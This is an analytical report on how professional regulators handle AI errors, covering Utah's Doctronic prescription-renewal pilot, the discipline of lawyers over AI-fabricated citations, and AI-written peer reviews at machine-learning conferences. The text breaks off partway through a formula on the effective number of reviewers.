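Supporters argue that many people go without medicines because they cannot get a renewal in time. Doctronic's proposal says that all but five Utah counties have too few primary care doctors in at least part of their territory. The Office cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in the state have no primary care provider. In January Medical Economics quoted the example of someone who runs out of blood pressure pills and misses doses while waiting three weeks for an appointment, which raises the risk of a stroke.

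The Office also cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as directed is associated with 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. That estimate is a poor guide to how much this pilot could help, because people also stop taking drugs over cost, side effects or forgetfulness, and faster renewals would not help most of them. Drug Topics adds that patients have to ask Doctronic for the renewal, though many learn that they have run out only when the pharmacy tells them. The pharmacy may then contact their usual doctor anyway.

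Supporters have a stronger case when they compare the system with current practice. The Office describes clinicians working through queues of renewal requests with little attention to recent tests, and telehealth companies renewing drugs for people they have never met. Utah also lets pharmacists dispense an emergency supply of a regular medicine, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, without a prescriber's permission. The Office argued that requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's full medical record would hold it to a higher standard than several of these channels.

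The Office conceded the weak points of its comparison. An emergency doctor without the record can at least examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember her. Doctronic's system has neither advantage, and past results matter most in long-term illness. A Surescripts record shows which drugs a patient received but not her blood tests. In the lisinopril case, the system would have information about the failing kidneys only if the patient knew about the test and mentioned it, or if the system had her record from another source.

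Under the memorandum, Doctronic should encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video visit, and should note the reason when they refuse. The Office thought a strict requirement would add little safety, because the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That reasoning is doubtful for lisinopril, since doctors commonly check potassium and kidney function in people who take it. The memorandum proposes a blood test for patients on chlorthalidone, another blood pressure drug, but not for those on lisinopril.

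### The medical board asks the state to stop

In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it was "made aware of this agreement only after its implementation", when patients could already use the pilot system. Eleven of its fourteen members, physicians and physician assistants, signed the letter. They argued that every renewal requires a new clinical judgment about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who renew without one may stay on poor treatment for months or years. They strongly recommended that the state suspend the program immediately.

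The directors of the Division and the Office refused the next day. They replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a physician was approving every renewal in phase one, and that the program was therefore already operating at the standard of care. They noted that the board "serves in an advisory capacity" and invited its members to look at the data and comment on future proposals. They added in a footnote that the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

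The state had the better argument about renewals. The board's account of them describes good practice, but the Office's evidence suggests that many renewals fall well short of it, so the members were holding the software to a standard that their own profession often misses. The board had the better argument about oversight, because the state defended the pilot by pointing to phase one, which requires physician approval before dispatch, and the later phases remove that requirement. In its reply, the state offered the board a chance to discuss progress before those phases begin, but no vote.

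The dispute also shows how little authority Utah had delegated to the profession. Most of the board's members asked for a suspension, and two officials could decline the request within a day. In a state where the board itself makes disciplinary decisions, a similar waiver might need the board's agreement, depending on how the legislature wrote the sandbox law.

Advice did have some effect. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards criticised particular drugs, the Office's May memorandum proposed removing flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, from the list. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, it proposed questions about bleeding before each renewal, a physician visit at about three months and current laboratory results on file. It also proposed that the system stop renewing short courses of steroids that patients are meant to taper off.

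### Objections from outside Utah

The dispute reached a national audience in July. AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) described a program that had "quietly launched" and set off a debate about whether AI was ready for tasks that only doctors had previously been able to perform. The state had announced the pilot in a press release, so "quietly" describes the medical board's experience better than the public's. On the same day as the AP article, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) said that Utah was letting a chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor. The agreement allows this, but a physician was still approving each renewal.

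Doctors' organisations had objected from the start. KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah* reported a warning from John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, that AI without physician input poses serious risks. His objection applies more to phase three than to anything Doctronic has done so far.

"No software application holds a medical license", the advocacy group Public Citizen and others wrote to the FSMB in July. They objected that licensed clinicians remain exposed to professional liability while AI companies try to avoid equivalent liability. They asked the boards to insist that AI perform no act of medical practice "absent clear physician accountability", and that a licensed clinician remain answerable for each diagnosis, prescription and renewal. Their *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) also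 warns that patients may struggle to find out who is responsible and to get the records that would show what happened.

The Utah agreement conflicts with that demand because it releases the named prescriber. But under the advocates' solution, a clinician who must answer for each renewal has to review each one, so the system saves little of the time it was meant to save. If she answers for renewals without reviewing them, the board is back to disciplining people for decisions they did not make.

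### What the pilot has found so far

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted an update on its page for the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the cases where its system and the physicians disagreed, and it rated none above "minor-to-moderate" risk. An outside security test had found weaknesses under deliberate misuse, but the Office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The Office had no robust evidence of benefits yet, only anecdotes about convenience, round-the-clock service and support for several languages.

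The first figures came out in May. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. TechTarget reported that the system referred the other 28% to a physician. Out of every 100 requests, physicians therefore accepted about 66 of the system's renewals and disagreed with six or seven.

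If the same rates held for the 1,000 patients of phase two, with one request each, about 65 renewals that a physician would disagree with would reach a pharmacy before the physician read them. In phase three, physicians would never see most such cases. Many might be harmless, given the risk ratings, and two doctors would sometimes disagree about the same renewal too. Without knowing how often physicians reject each other's renewals, nobody can tell whether 91% is good.

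The figures also come from a small sample, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the Office has begun an independent review. A physician who sees the system's recommendation first may also be inclined to accept it. Before the pilot, the company had reported much closer agreement in a study of 500 urgent-care cases, where the system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. The company's two founders were among that study's authors. Urgent care is a different task from renewing long-term medicines, and the study and the pilot did not measure quite the same thing, but the gap between their results is a reason not to assume that results on one task will hold for the other.

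Ten months after its launch, the pilot was still in phase one. Tanner (2026), in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, reported on 4 November that a licensed practitioner was authorising every request. Phase one was supposed to cover 250 patients, so either few people had used the service or the state was not yet satisfied that it was safe enough to move on. The slow start is reassuring about safety, but it also means there is hardly any evidence yet on access and missed medication, which the pilot was set up to provide. The original twelve months were due to end in late October, so the state has presumably extended the agreement.

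Other companies started pilots without waiting for the results. By October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) listed pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI alongside Doctronic's, and reported that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. The Department of Commerce's January announcement named Arizona and Texas as states with their own AI sandboxes and Wyoming as about to set one up. Legislatures elsewhere are taking different approaches. Tanner cites a count of more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, 33 of which had become law in 22 states by the end of July.

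### The Federation's policy moves from the doctor to the software

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) advises the 70 state medical and osteopathic boards but has no power over doctors itself. Delegates from the boards vote on its policies. In April 2024 they adopted recommendations on AI in clinical practice, which the FSMB released in May (FSMB, 2024). The policy did not change licensees' duties, and it held physicians responsible for their use of AI. Its advice focused on educating clinicians, human accountability, informed consent and privacy.

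The policy of the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) holds the physician responsible. That suited the tools of 2024, most of which drafted notes or suggested diagnoses to a doctor. JD Supra reported that the policy also asked boards to review how their state's law defines the practice of medicine, regardless of who or what performs it. Doctronic cited the FSMB's call for collaboration in support of its proposal to Utah. The resulting agreement released the named prescriber from discipline, which is hard to reconcile with the FSMB's policy.

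By spring 2026 the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) could no longer assume that a physician was present. On 19 May it announced a group to draft guidance for boards, with particular emphasis on tools that perform clinical functions "with limited or no direct physician supervision" (*Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026). The group's tasks included reviewing state sandboxes and AI services sold directly to consumers, and recommending what boards should expect on practitioners' qualifications, disclosure to patients, documentation and the standard of care for AI tools.

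Landi (2026), in *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*, reports that in December the FSMB recommended doctor-level standards for tools that deliver medical services, such as diagnosing a condition or renewing a prescription. She adds that the recommendations could have a major effect on companies if state boards adopt them.

Under a doctor-level standard, the board could judge the lisinopril renewal by asking whether a competent doctor would have checked the patient's kidneys, regardless of who or what approved it. The board would still have no licensee to sanction, which is why some legislators propose licensing the software itself.

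The standard also works differently for software. Boards judge doctors one case at a time and have never had to set a required accuracy rate for them, but a regulator deciding whether to allow a system needs to know how often it may be wrong. In Tanner's article, Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI, asked whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for a tool that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. "We don't know the answer to these questions," he said.

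Adopting the standard would also have less effect in some states than in others. A board that makes its own disciplinary decisions could apply it to the doctors and companies under its jurisdiction. Utah's medical board could only recommend it to the Division, which has already agreed not to enforce much of the existing law against Doctronic.

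## Can bar discipline reach an error made by AI?

A bar can discipline errors made by AI more easily than Utah's medical board can, because a lawyer still has to sign every court filing. Utah promised not to discipline the physician whose name appears on an AI renewal. By contrast, when opponents accused a Los Angeles attorney of filing AI fabrications, a California appeal court held that "the signatory attorney is responsible for the content of the brief" whether or not he had used AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025).

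### The duties behind a signature

Most American states model their rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which have no force until a state adopts them. Rule 1.1 requires competence, and according to an official comment, lawyers should keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology. Rule 3.3, on candour, forbids a lawyer to "knowingly" make a false statement of law to a court or leave one uncorrected. Rule 5.3 requires lawyers who directly supervise nonlawyers, such as paralegals, to make reasonable efforts to ensure that their conduct is compatible with a lawyer's obligations. In 2012 the association changed "assistants" in that rule's title to "assistance", which makes it easier to apply the rule to software.

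In federal courts, a lawyer who signs a brief certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports her case. The rule does not require her to have written the brief. Partners have long signed briefs that juniors drafted, so the assumption that the signer did the work was always weaker in court than in a clinic. A judge takes the signature to mean that the signer has checked the brief and adopts it.

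The association applied these duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. Under the opinion, lawyers may use the tools, and the managers of law firms should set clear policies. How much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. Lawyers may not leave client advice or other work that needs their own judgment to AI alone.

Courts have since become stricter about citations. In 2025 a California appeal court warned in *Noland v. Land of the Free* that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible attorney "has not personally read and verified", according to the Daily Journal. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that the State Bar of California has proposed adding a duty to verify to its candour rule, and that Texas has proposed treating a signature on a filing as a statement that its citations are genuine. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*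 (2026) describes a similar change to Florida's court rules.

### What the bar charges a lawyer with

In March 2026 Nebraska's highest court ruled on a divorce appeal, *Prososki v. Regan*. The husband's lawyer, W. Gregory Lake, had filed a brief with invented cases and quotations, and real cases that did not support his points. About 57 of its 63 citations contained errors, according to News Channel Nebraska's *Nebraska attorney faces suspension over alleged AI use* (2026). Lake cited one "Kennedy v. Kennedy" five times, partly to argue that the law favours joint custody, although Nebraska law favours no particular custody arrangement.

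Lake denied using AI. He blamed a cracked laptop screen, filing the wrong draft, and careless copying from Westlaw, a legal research database. The Nebraska Supreme Court did not believe that he had filed the wrong draft, but it did not decide whether AI had produced the brief, because its analysis was "ultimately the same" either way. It relied on the duties of competence, diligence and candour that already bound him.

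The candour rule was difficult to apply because a lawyer who trusts a chatbot may sincerely believe what he files. The court agreed with other courts that failing to verify the law in a brief can count as making a false statement "knowingly". That reading stretches the word and puts a careless lawyer under the same rule as a liar. The court added that, in any case, Lake had not tried to correct anything until his opponent complained. It struck out the brief, dismissed his client's appeal and referred Lake to the state's Counsel for Discipline. Local television reported a temporary suspension in April, according to *Nebraska AI License Suspension* (2026), a page by Vaquill, which sells legal data.

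California's settlement with Sepideh Ardestani is more explicit about the offence. Her motion in an employment case cited two nonexistent cases and misquoted or misdescribed others. She blamed handwritten notes, which she never produced. The State Bar Court of California's *Stipulation re Facts, Conclusions of Law, and Disposition* lists two violations. She failed to act competently by "signing and submitting" the motion without verifying its citations, and she committed an act of moral turpitude, California's term for seriously dishonest or immoral conduct, by putting false citations before the court through gross negligence.

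It remained "unclear to date" how the false citations got into the motion, so the bar punished Ardestani without establishing that AI was involved. As precedent for the penalty, the parties cited a 1991 case in which a lawyer had attached his client's pre-signed verification forms to answers the client had not checked. The penalty was a one-year suspension, of which Ardestani would serve 30 days. She must also take an ethics examination and ten hours of technology training, including at least five on the benefits and risks of AI in legal work. The bar charged two other lawyers, Steven Thomas Romeyn and Omid Emile Khalifeh, over alleged AI misuse, according to Law360's *Calif. Bar Touts Crackdown On Alleged Atty AI Misuse*.

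False citations ended up in a Georgia judge's order after Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney, used AI to draft it. The order denied a new trial to Hannah Payne, who had been convicted of murder. American judges often sign orders that one side has drafted. Leslie's appeal briefs were also faulty. The state's highest court listed nine suspect cases, and she then identified 12 more that she had not checked and that did not support her arguments, according to ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use*.

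In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Georgia barred Leslie from practising before it for six months, ordered her to take 12 extra hours of legal education, and admonished her and her office "for failing to verify the accuracy of case citations". It also vacated the order against Payne, as Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026) reports. The judge had also signed it without checking, but the court left any proceedings to the state bar and the commission that disciplines judges, in a passage that Spill reproduces.

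In each case, the bar punishes the lawyer for failing to check the AI's work. A lawyer who files an unchecked brief that happens to be accurate has committed the same offence, but nobody will complain, because it is the AI's mistake that exposes the failure to check.

As with complaints against doctors, the process has no step for correcting the tool. Courts also learn little about the tool. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions on AI fabrications. Vaquill (2026) counted 587 American entries involving a lawyer and found a named AI tool in only 117. In most of the rest, nobody could report the error to the developer even if a court wanted to.

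### Lying about it afterwards

Lawyers often receive harsher penalties because of what they say after an opponent notices the error. In spring 2025 Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland attorney, cited four nonexistent cases in a federal lawsuit. When ordered to produce them, she sent the court 1,395 pages of other case law. She admitted using AI only when the judge asked her at a contempt hearing. In November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio suspended her indefinitely, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). Her suspension is a poor guide to how the court would punish invented citations alone, because the bar's complaint covered five client matters and Wilson owed more than $647,000 in court judgments.

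In June 2026, the federal appeals court for the western states fined two immigration lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. Vaquill quotes the court as saying that "lesser sanctions may have been warranted" if the lawyers had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they first asked to correct the brief.

Ordinary discipline works well here. The bar can question the lawyer, compare her account with the record and punish her for a false one, because that conduct is her own however the brief was produced.

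### England: *Ayinde* and *Mazur*

The English High Court reached a similar position in June 2025, in two cases it decided together as *Ayinde*. In the first, a junior barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a housing claim against a London council. She denied using AI. The judges concluded that she had either deliberately invented the citations or falsely denied using AI, and that either would meet the threshold for contempt of court. They referred her to her regulator but did not start contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and her supervision was in question.

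In the second case, an £89 million claim against a Qatari bank, 18 of 45 citations were to cases that did not exist. The client had done the research with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. Lawyers do not normally delegate legal research to their clients, but the solicitor still had to answer for the errors. The judges said that guidance to the profession was not enough alone, and that heads of chambers and managing partners had to take practical measures. They listed a court's powers, from public admonition to a referral to the police.

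*Ayinde* concerned the checking of work, while *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys*, a dispute over unpaid legal fees, concerned how much work a solicitor may delegate. The Legal Services Act 2007 makes it an offence to conduct litigation, which includes starting a claim, without authorisation. An unauthorised employee of a solicitors' firm had run the case against the debtors. In September 2025 the High Court held that such an employee may support a solicitor who conducts litigation, but may not conduct it himself, even under supervision.

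Many firms relied on supervised staff for this work, and CILEX, the professional body for legal executives, appealed. In 2026 the Court of Appeal reversed the ruling. It held that an unauthorised person may carry out the tasks of litigation on behalf of an authorised one, who must remain responsible for those tasks and properly direct and supervise them.

The two rulings have very different consequences for the use of AI. Under the High Court's approach, a solicitor who let software prepare and issue claims would have risked a finding that no authorised person was conducting the case. Under the Court of Appeal's approach, she has a good argument that she may delegate these tasks if she genuinely controls them. Because software is not a legal person, responsibility would rest with the people who use it.

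It is much less clear what supervising software involves. A solicitor learns over months which of her juniors are careless, and can ask them why they chose a particular date or defendant. She has little time to do either with software that issues hundreds of claims a week.

### Does the threat of discipline work?

Courts have punished lawyers for invented citations since June 2023, when a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*. Rodriguez (2026), a professor of legal writing, notes that *Mata* was supposed to deter others, but that such filings by attorneys then rose alarmingly in federal courts. Vaquill's count of American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and reached 361 by mid-October 2026.

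More lawyers began using AI in those years, so the rise does not prove that punishment had no effect. Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves, who have no licence to lose, helps a little. If the threat of discipline had much effect, lawyers' share of cases should fall. In January 2026, lawyers accounted for 312 of the 806 cases in the database, or 39%, according to the Daily Journal. In October they accounted for 587 of 1,492 American entries, also 39%. The two counts cover different sets of countries, and lawyers may have adopted AI faster than the public. Still, the counts show no sign of a strong deterrent effect.

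The number of new cases may now be falling. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin had found 2,334 cases worldwide by late November. He logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. The latest figures will probably rise, because courts rule months after a filing and Charlotin finds some decisions late. He mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

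Evidence about the models is mixed. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT on the same 92 drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 citations. About a quarter of GPT-3.5's citations were false. The rate fell to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-5.1, so Charlotin may well be right about 2026. The study also found that newer models cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

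Deterrence generally depends more on how likely and how quick a punishment is than on how severe it is. Vaquill found a professional sanction recorded in 116 of the 587 American lawyer entries, or one in five. The median sum, where a court ordered payment, was $3,000. Discipline is also slow:

| Lawyer | Brief filed | Court sanction | Suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake, Nebraska | July 2025 | March 2026 | April 2026, temporary |
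| Ardestani, California | March 2025 | September 2025 | April 2026, 30 days |
| Wilson, Ohio | Spring 2025 | October 2025 | November 2026, indefinite |

Opponents noticed the errors within about four weeks in all three cases. Most of the delay came afterwards, from investigations and hearings that protect the lawyer and that a bar could hardly drop. A lawyer who drafts with AI can file many briefs in the nine to nineteen months before a suspension.

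Lawyers don't always learn from court sanctions. AEI, a Washington think tank, describes a Massachusetts judge who refused to let a Florida lawyer appear in his court. A federal judge in Wyoming had sanctioned the lawyer in 2025 over eight invented cases, and the Massachusetts judge saw no evidence "that he has learned from his mistakes". Masnick reported in June 2026 that lawyers for an American campaign group had filed a corrected brief containing more fake cases. Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* points out that nobody keeps a central record of sanctions, so it is not known whether larger fines or referrals to the bar work better.

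A barrister's blog had counted 100 suspected and confirmed British cases of AI hallucinations or fake citations by 28 October 2026 (Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). More than a year after *Ayinde*, a senior Crown prosecutor cited an invented case to the High Court in England. The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI answer to an internet search, according to a quotation in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026).

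### Errors that are harder to see

Invented cases are the easiest AI error for a court to catch, because anyone with a database can look a case up. It takes more work to catch a real case that does not support the lawyer's point, and *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) treats this as the larger problem. Correcting the visible error may leave a less obvious one in place. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case in which a lawyer responded to a complaint about fabricated quotations by deleting the quotation marks and leaving the false descriptions of the cases.

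Software can do some of this checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from old appeal briefs and had AI models look for them. Their summary, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, reports that GPT-5, with access to legal databases, caught every nonexistent case and 84% of the misdescribed ones. It also raised many false alarms. The overall scores in the paper imply that more than half of its warnings were wrong, so a clerk would still have to read the cases.

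Checking a brief against a database cannot reveal a bad argument. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks 2026) cites tests in which the strongest models sometimes dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or conceded points that the client could have kept. Such a brief looks like ordinary legal work, so only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice the error, and that lawyer may be the one who did not read the brief.

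Bars have seldom punished weak strategy, because competent lawyers disagree about it. A client who sues for malpractice usually has to show that a better lawyer would have got a better result. As models stop inventing cases, a larger share of their remaining errors will be errors of strategy. A fall in Charlotin's numbers would then mean that the errors courts can see have become rarer, but it would be little evidence about the rest.

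### Clients without a lawyer

People who represent themselves account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries in Vaquill's count, or 59%, and they have no lawyer to discipline. A court can punish the litigant, as a Missouri court did when it ordered one to pay $10,000 towards an opponent's legal fees over 22 fictitious citations. The penalty falls on the person who relied on the tool and was least able to check it, since the main legal databases charge for access. The company that supplied the advice was not before the court, and in Texas a disclaimer could protect it from a charge of unauthorised practice.

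People outside the legal profession also bring AI errors into court. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) relays a Guardian report that an English police officer used Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's personal statement, with instructions to make it as moving as possible and secure the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a statement this way, and the officer lost frontline duties. Bar discipline could not reach the officer, though the officer's employer could act.

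Keeping unrepresented people away from AI would also have a downside. Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* reports that Vera Scanlon, a federal magistrate judge in New York, has seen "better pleadings" from unrepresented people who use AI, along with invented cases. Many of them could not have afforded a lawyer. Courts also see only the people who file something. If a chatbot wrongly tells a tenant that she cannot challenge an eviction and she files nothing, a judge has no brief to check.

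## What happens to peer review when AI writes the reviews?

A court that finds an invented case in a brief knows which lawyer signed it, but a scholar who receives a strange review usually doesn't know who wrote it, because only the editor has the reviewers' names. If a reviewer had a chatbot write the review, the editor may never find out, because it looks much like any other.

Most of the evidence comes from conferences on AI research, which publish full papers after review, as journals do in other fields. Some put the reviews online, so outsiders can study them. AI researchers have probably taken up AI tools faster than other scholars, but others use them too. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) cites a *Nature* report that more than half of researchers now use AI for peer review, often against guidance.

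### An exchange of unpaid work

At a conference, three or four reviewers report on each paper's strengths and weaknesses and score it. The authors can often reply. An "area chair", who acts as editor, then writes a summary review and recommends acceptance or rejection. Public funders judge grant applications in a similar way. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, a few scientists score each application separately, and a panel then discusses the stronger ones.

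Researchers review other people's work for little pay because other people review theirs. If a paper gets four reviews, its authors need to write about four between them to keep the exchange in balance. For the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, a little over four each, according to ICLR's *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process*. The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence received more than 30,000 initial submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and needed a committee of over 28,000 people.

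Peer review assumes that both papers and reviews take effort to produce. A paper used to take months to write, which limited reviewers' workload. A detailed review also showed that someone had read the paper, since inventing one would have taken nearly as much work. AI makes both quick to produce. The economist Alex Imas has pointed out that checking whether an AI-written review is any good still takes about as long as reviewing the paper, so an overloaded area chair is unlikely to do it.

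Editors ask several people to review a paper because they assume the reviews will be independent. They also assume that each report is the reviewer's own opinion, which is just as important because they chose her for what she knows. If she pastes in a chatbot's answer, the editor gets an opinion he could have got from the chatbot himself for less than a dollar.

### How many reviews does AI write?

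In November 2025 Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, ran its newest tool on the reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The tool estimates how heavily AI has edited a text and sorts it into one of five categories: fully human, lightly, moderately or heavily AI-edited, and fully AI-generated. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that the tool classed 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. As a check, the company also ran the tool on ICLR reviews from 2022, which predate ChatGPT, and it classed none as fully AI-generated and about one in 10,000 as heavily edited.

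That check covers only purely human text. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested reviews that combine human and AI work. They started with 3,499 human reviews from 2017 or earlier and had large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, produce new versions with varying amounts of human input. Pangram's detector flagged none of the originals. It labelled as AI about 3% of the reviews that a model had only polished and more than 90% of those that a model had expanded from a person's key points.

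The 21% figure is therefore probably too high for the share of reviews to which the reviewer contributed nothing. It may be a fair estimate of the share whose wording came from AI, and it could even be low, because software that disguises AI text kept more than half of the fully AI-generated reviews from being labeled "AI". Most of those were labeled "mixed" instead.

A reviewer who lists her objections and lets software write them up has still formed the judgment herself. Emi argues that many ICLR reviewers relied on AI for more than wording, because scores rose with the amount of AI in the review, and help with wording alone should have left them unchanged. This evidence is suggestive, but lenient or hurried reviewers may also be more likely to use AI.

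When AI writes 21% of reviews, far more than 21% of papers receive an AI-written review. Suppose every paper gets four reviews and the AI-written ones are distributed at random. The chance that people wrote all four is 0.79⁴, or about 39%, so about 61% of papers get at least one AI-written review. That 61% consists of about 41% that get exactly one and about 20% that get two or more.

The real distribution was close to this. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei et al., 2026) used Pangram's labels to analyse ICLR 2026. Of 14,174 papers, 8,108 (57%) had at least one review labelled as fully AI-generated. On 93 papers every review had that label, so the area chair may have been the only person to form a judgment.

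Area chairs use AI too. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) found signs of substantial AI use in up to 49% of the summary reviews at ICLR 2025. Among papers with the same reviewer scores, the odds of acceptance were about 24% higher when the summary showed such signs. But the chairs apparently weren't just following the software. When the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the reviews of 230 papers and asked it to decide, it accepted 44, while the chairs had accepted 107.

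### ICML's two policies

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) let its 2026 reviewers choose between two rules. One banned any use of language models for reviewing. The other let reviewers use them to understand the paper, find related work and polish their own text, but prohibited "delegation of judgement and critique of the paper to LLMs". Under both rules, reviewers remained responsible for everything in their reviews. Authors could insist that their paper go only to reviewers under the no-AI rule.

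Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) explain the organisers' reasons in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, citing small surveys of past reviewers, one of which had only 74 replies. About 40% of the reviewers strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred limited use. Some 40% said that losing AI help with writing would hamper them and that they might stop reviewing altogether, which a conference that relies on volunteers can't easily ignore.

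Each submission also had to name one of its authors as a reviewer, and an author who wanted no AI used to review her paper had to accept the same rule when she reviewed. The organisers assigned the no-AI rule only to people who had chosen it or had said they would accept either rule.

In March 2026 the organisers announced that 506 of these reviewers had used AI anyway, in 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews at the conference. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reviewing as the named author of a submission, and the organisers rejected all 497 papers involved. They also deleted the 795 reviews and removed 51 people who had used AI in more than half of their reviews.

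Agarwal and colleagues describe the method in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026). The organisers hid marks in the files they sent to reviewers, so that text a language model produced from those files would carry a trace. A person checked every flagged review, and the organisers put the chance of even one false accusation at 1 in 10,000. They acknowledge that the method may catch only the most careless copying, so 506 is a minimum. It can't be compared with ICLR's 21%, because that figure covers reviewers under looser rules and comes from a different kind of detection.

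The limited-use rule is much harder to enforce than a total ban. Saha and colleagues estimate that an error rate of 3% on polished reviews would produce 2,250 false accusations at a conference with 75,000 reviews. ICML's organisers allowed AI to polish reviews even though they knew this would rule out some detection tools. A total ban, however, would probably drive away some of the volunteer reviewers.

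### Kinder to weak papers

Sharma and colleagues tested whether AI-assisted reviewers favour AI-assisted papers. They collected more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three large conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text came from AI, and counted a text as AI-assisted if the estimate was above 15%. AI-assisted reviewers did seem to favour AI-assisted papers at ICLR in 2024 and 2025. They gave higher scores than human reviewers, and the gap was wider for AI-assisted papers.

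Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers used one human reviewer's score as a rough measure of each paper's quality and compared the remaining reviews. When that reviewer gave a paper 3 or less out of 10, AI-assisted reviews scored it about half a point higher than other human reviews did. For good papers there was almost no gap. AI-assisted reviewers were more lenient toward weak papers in general, and AI-assisted papers benefited more because a larger share of them were weak.

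The researchers then had GPT-4o review papers by itself. It gave nearly all of them a 6 or a 7, whatever their quality, and at ICLR a 6 is just above the acceptance line. Reviewers who work with AI must therefore be correcting some of its leniency or using it mainly to write up their own criticisms. GPT-4o dates from 2024, but more recent models were generous too. In an experiment by Baumann and colleagues on 60 ICLR papers, GPT-5.1 gave an average score of 7.3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 6.1, against 4.3 from the human reviewers.

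Baumann and colleagues also compared the content of the reviews by representing each text as a list of numbers and measuring how close the lists were. In their experiment, AI reviews of the same paper were clearly more alike than human ones. More than a fifth of Claude's reviews included some version of "how does the method handle". The difference was small among the real ICLR reviews, which suggests that the experiment's single prompt exaggerated it. Similar wording also doesn't prove similar judgment, so the scores are better evidence of whether reviewers agree.

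On that measure, the human reviews did better. The average human score ranked a randomly chosen accepted ICLR paper above a randomly chosen rejected one 82% of the time, and the average AI score did so 71% of the time. But this comparison favors the human reviews. ICLR had told area chairs which reviews two detectors both classed as entirely AI-generated, so the chairs may have given those reviews less weight. Most papers also had more human reviews than AI ones to average. Among papers with at least two of each, the figures were 80% for human reviews and 75% for AI reviews.

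### Why four reviews can count as fewer than two

A second opinion is worth less when it repeats the errors of the first, and simple statistics can show how much less. Suppose each score is the paper's true quality plus an error, that all errors have the same variance σ², and that any two of them correlate at r. The average of n scores then has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m fully independent scores has an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of reviewers:

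m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

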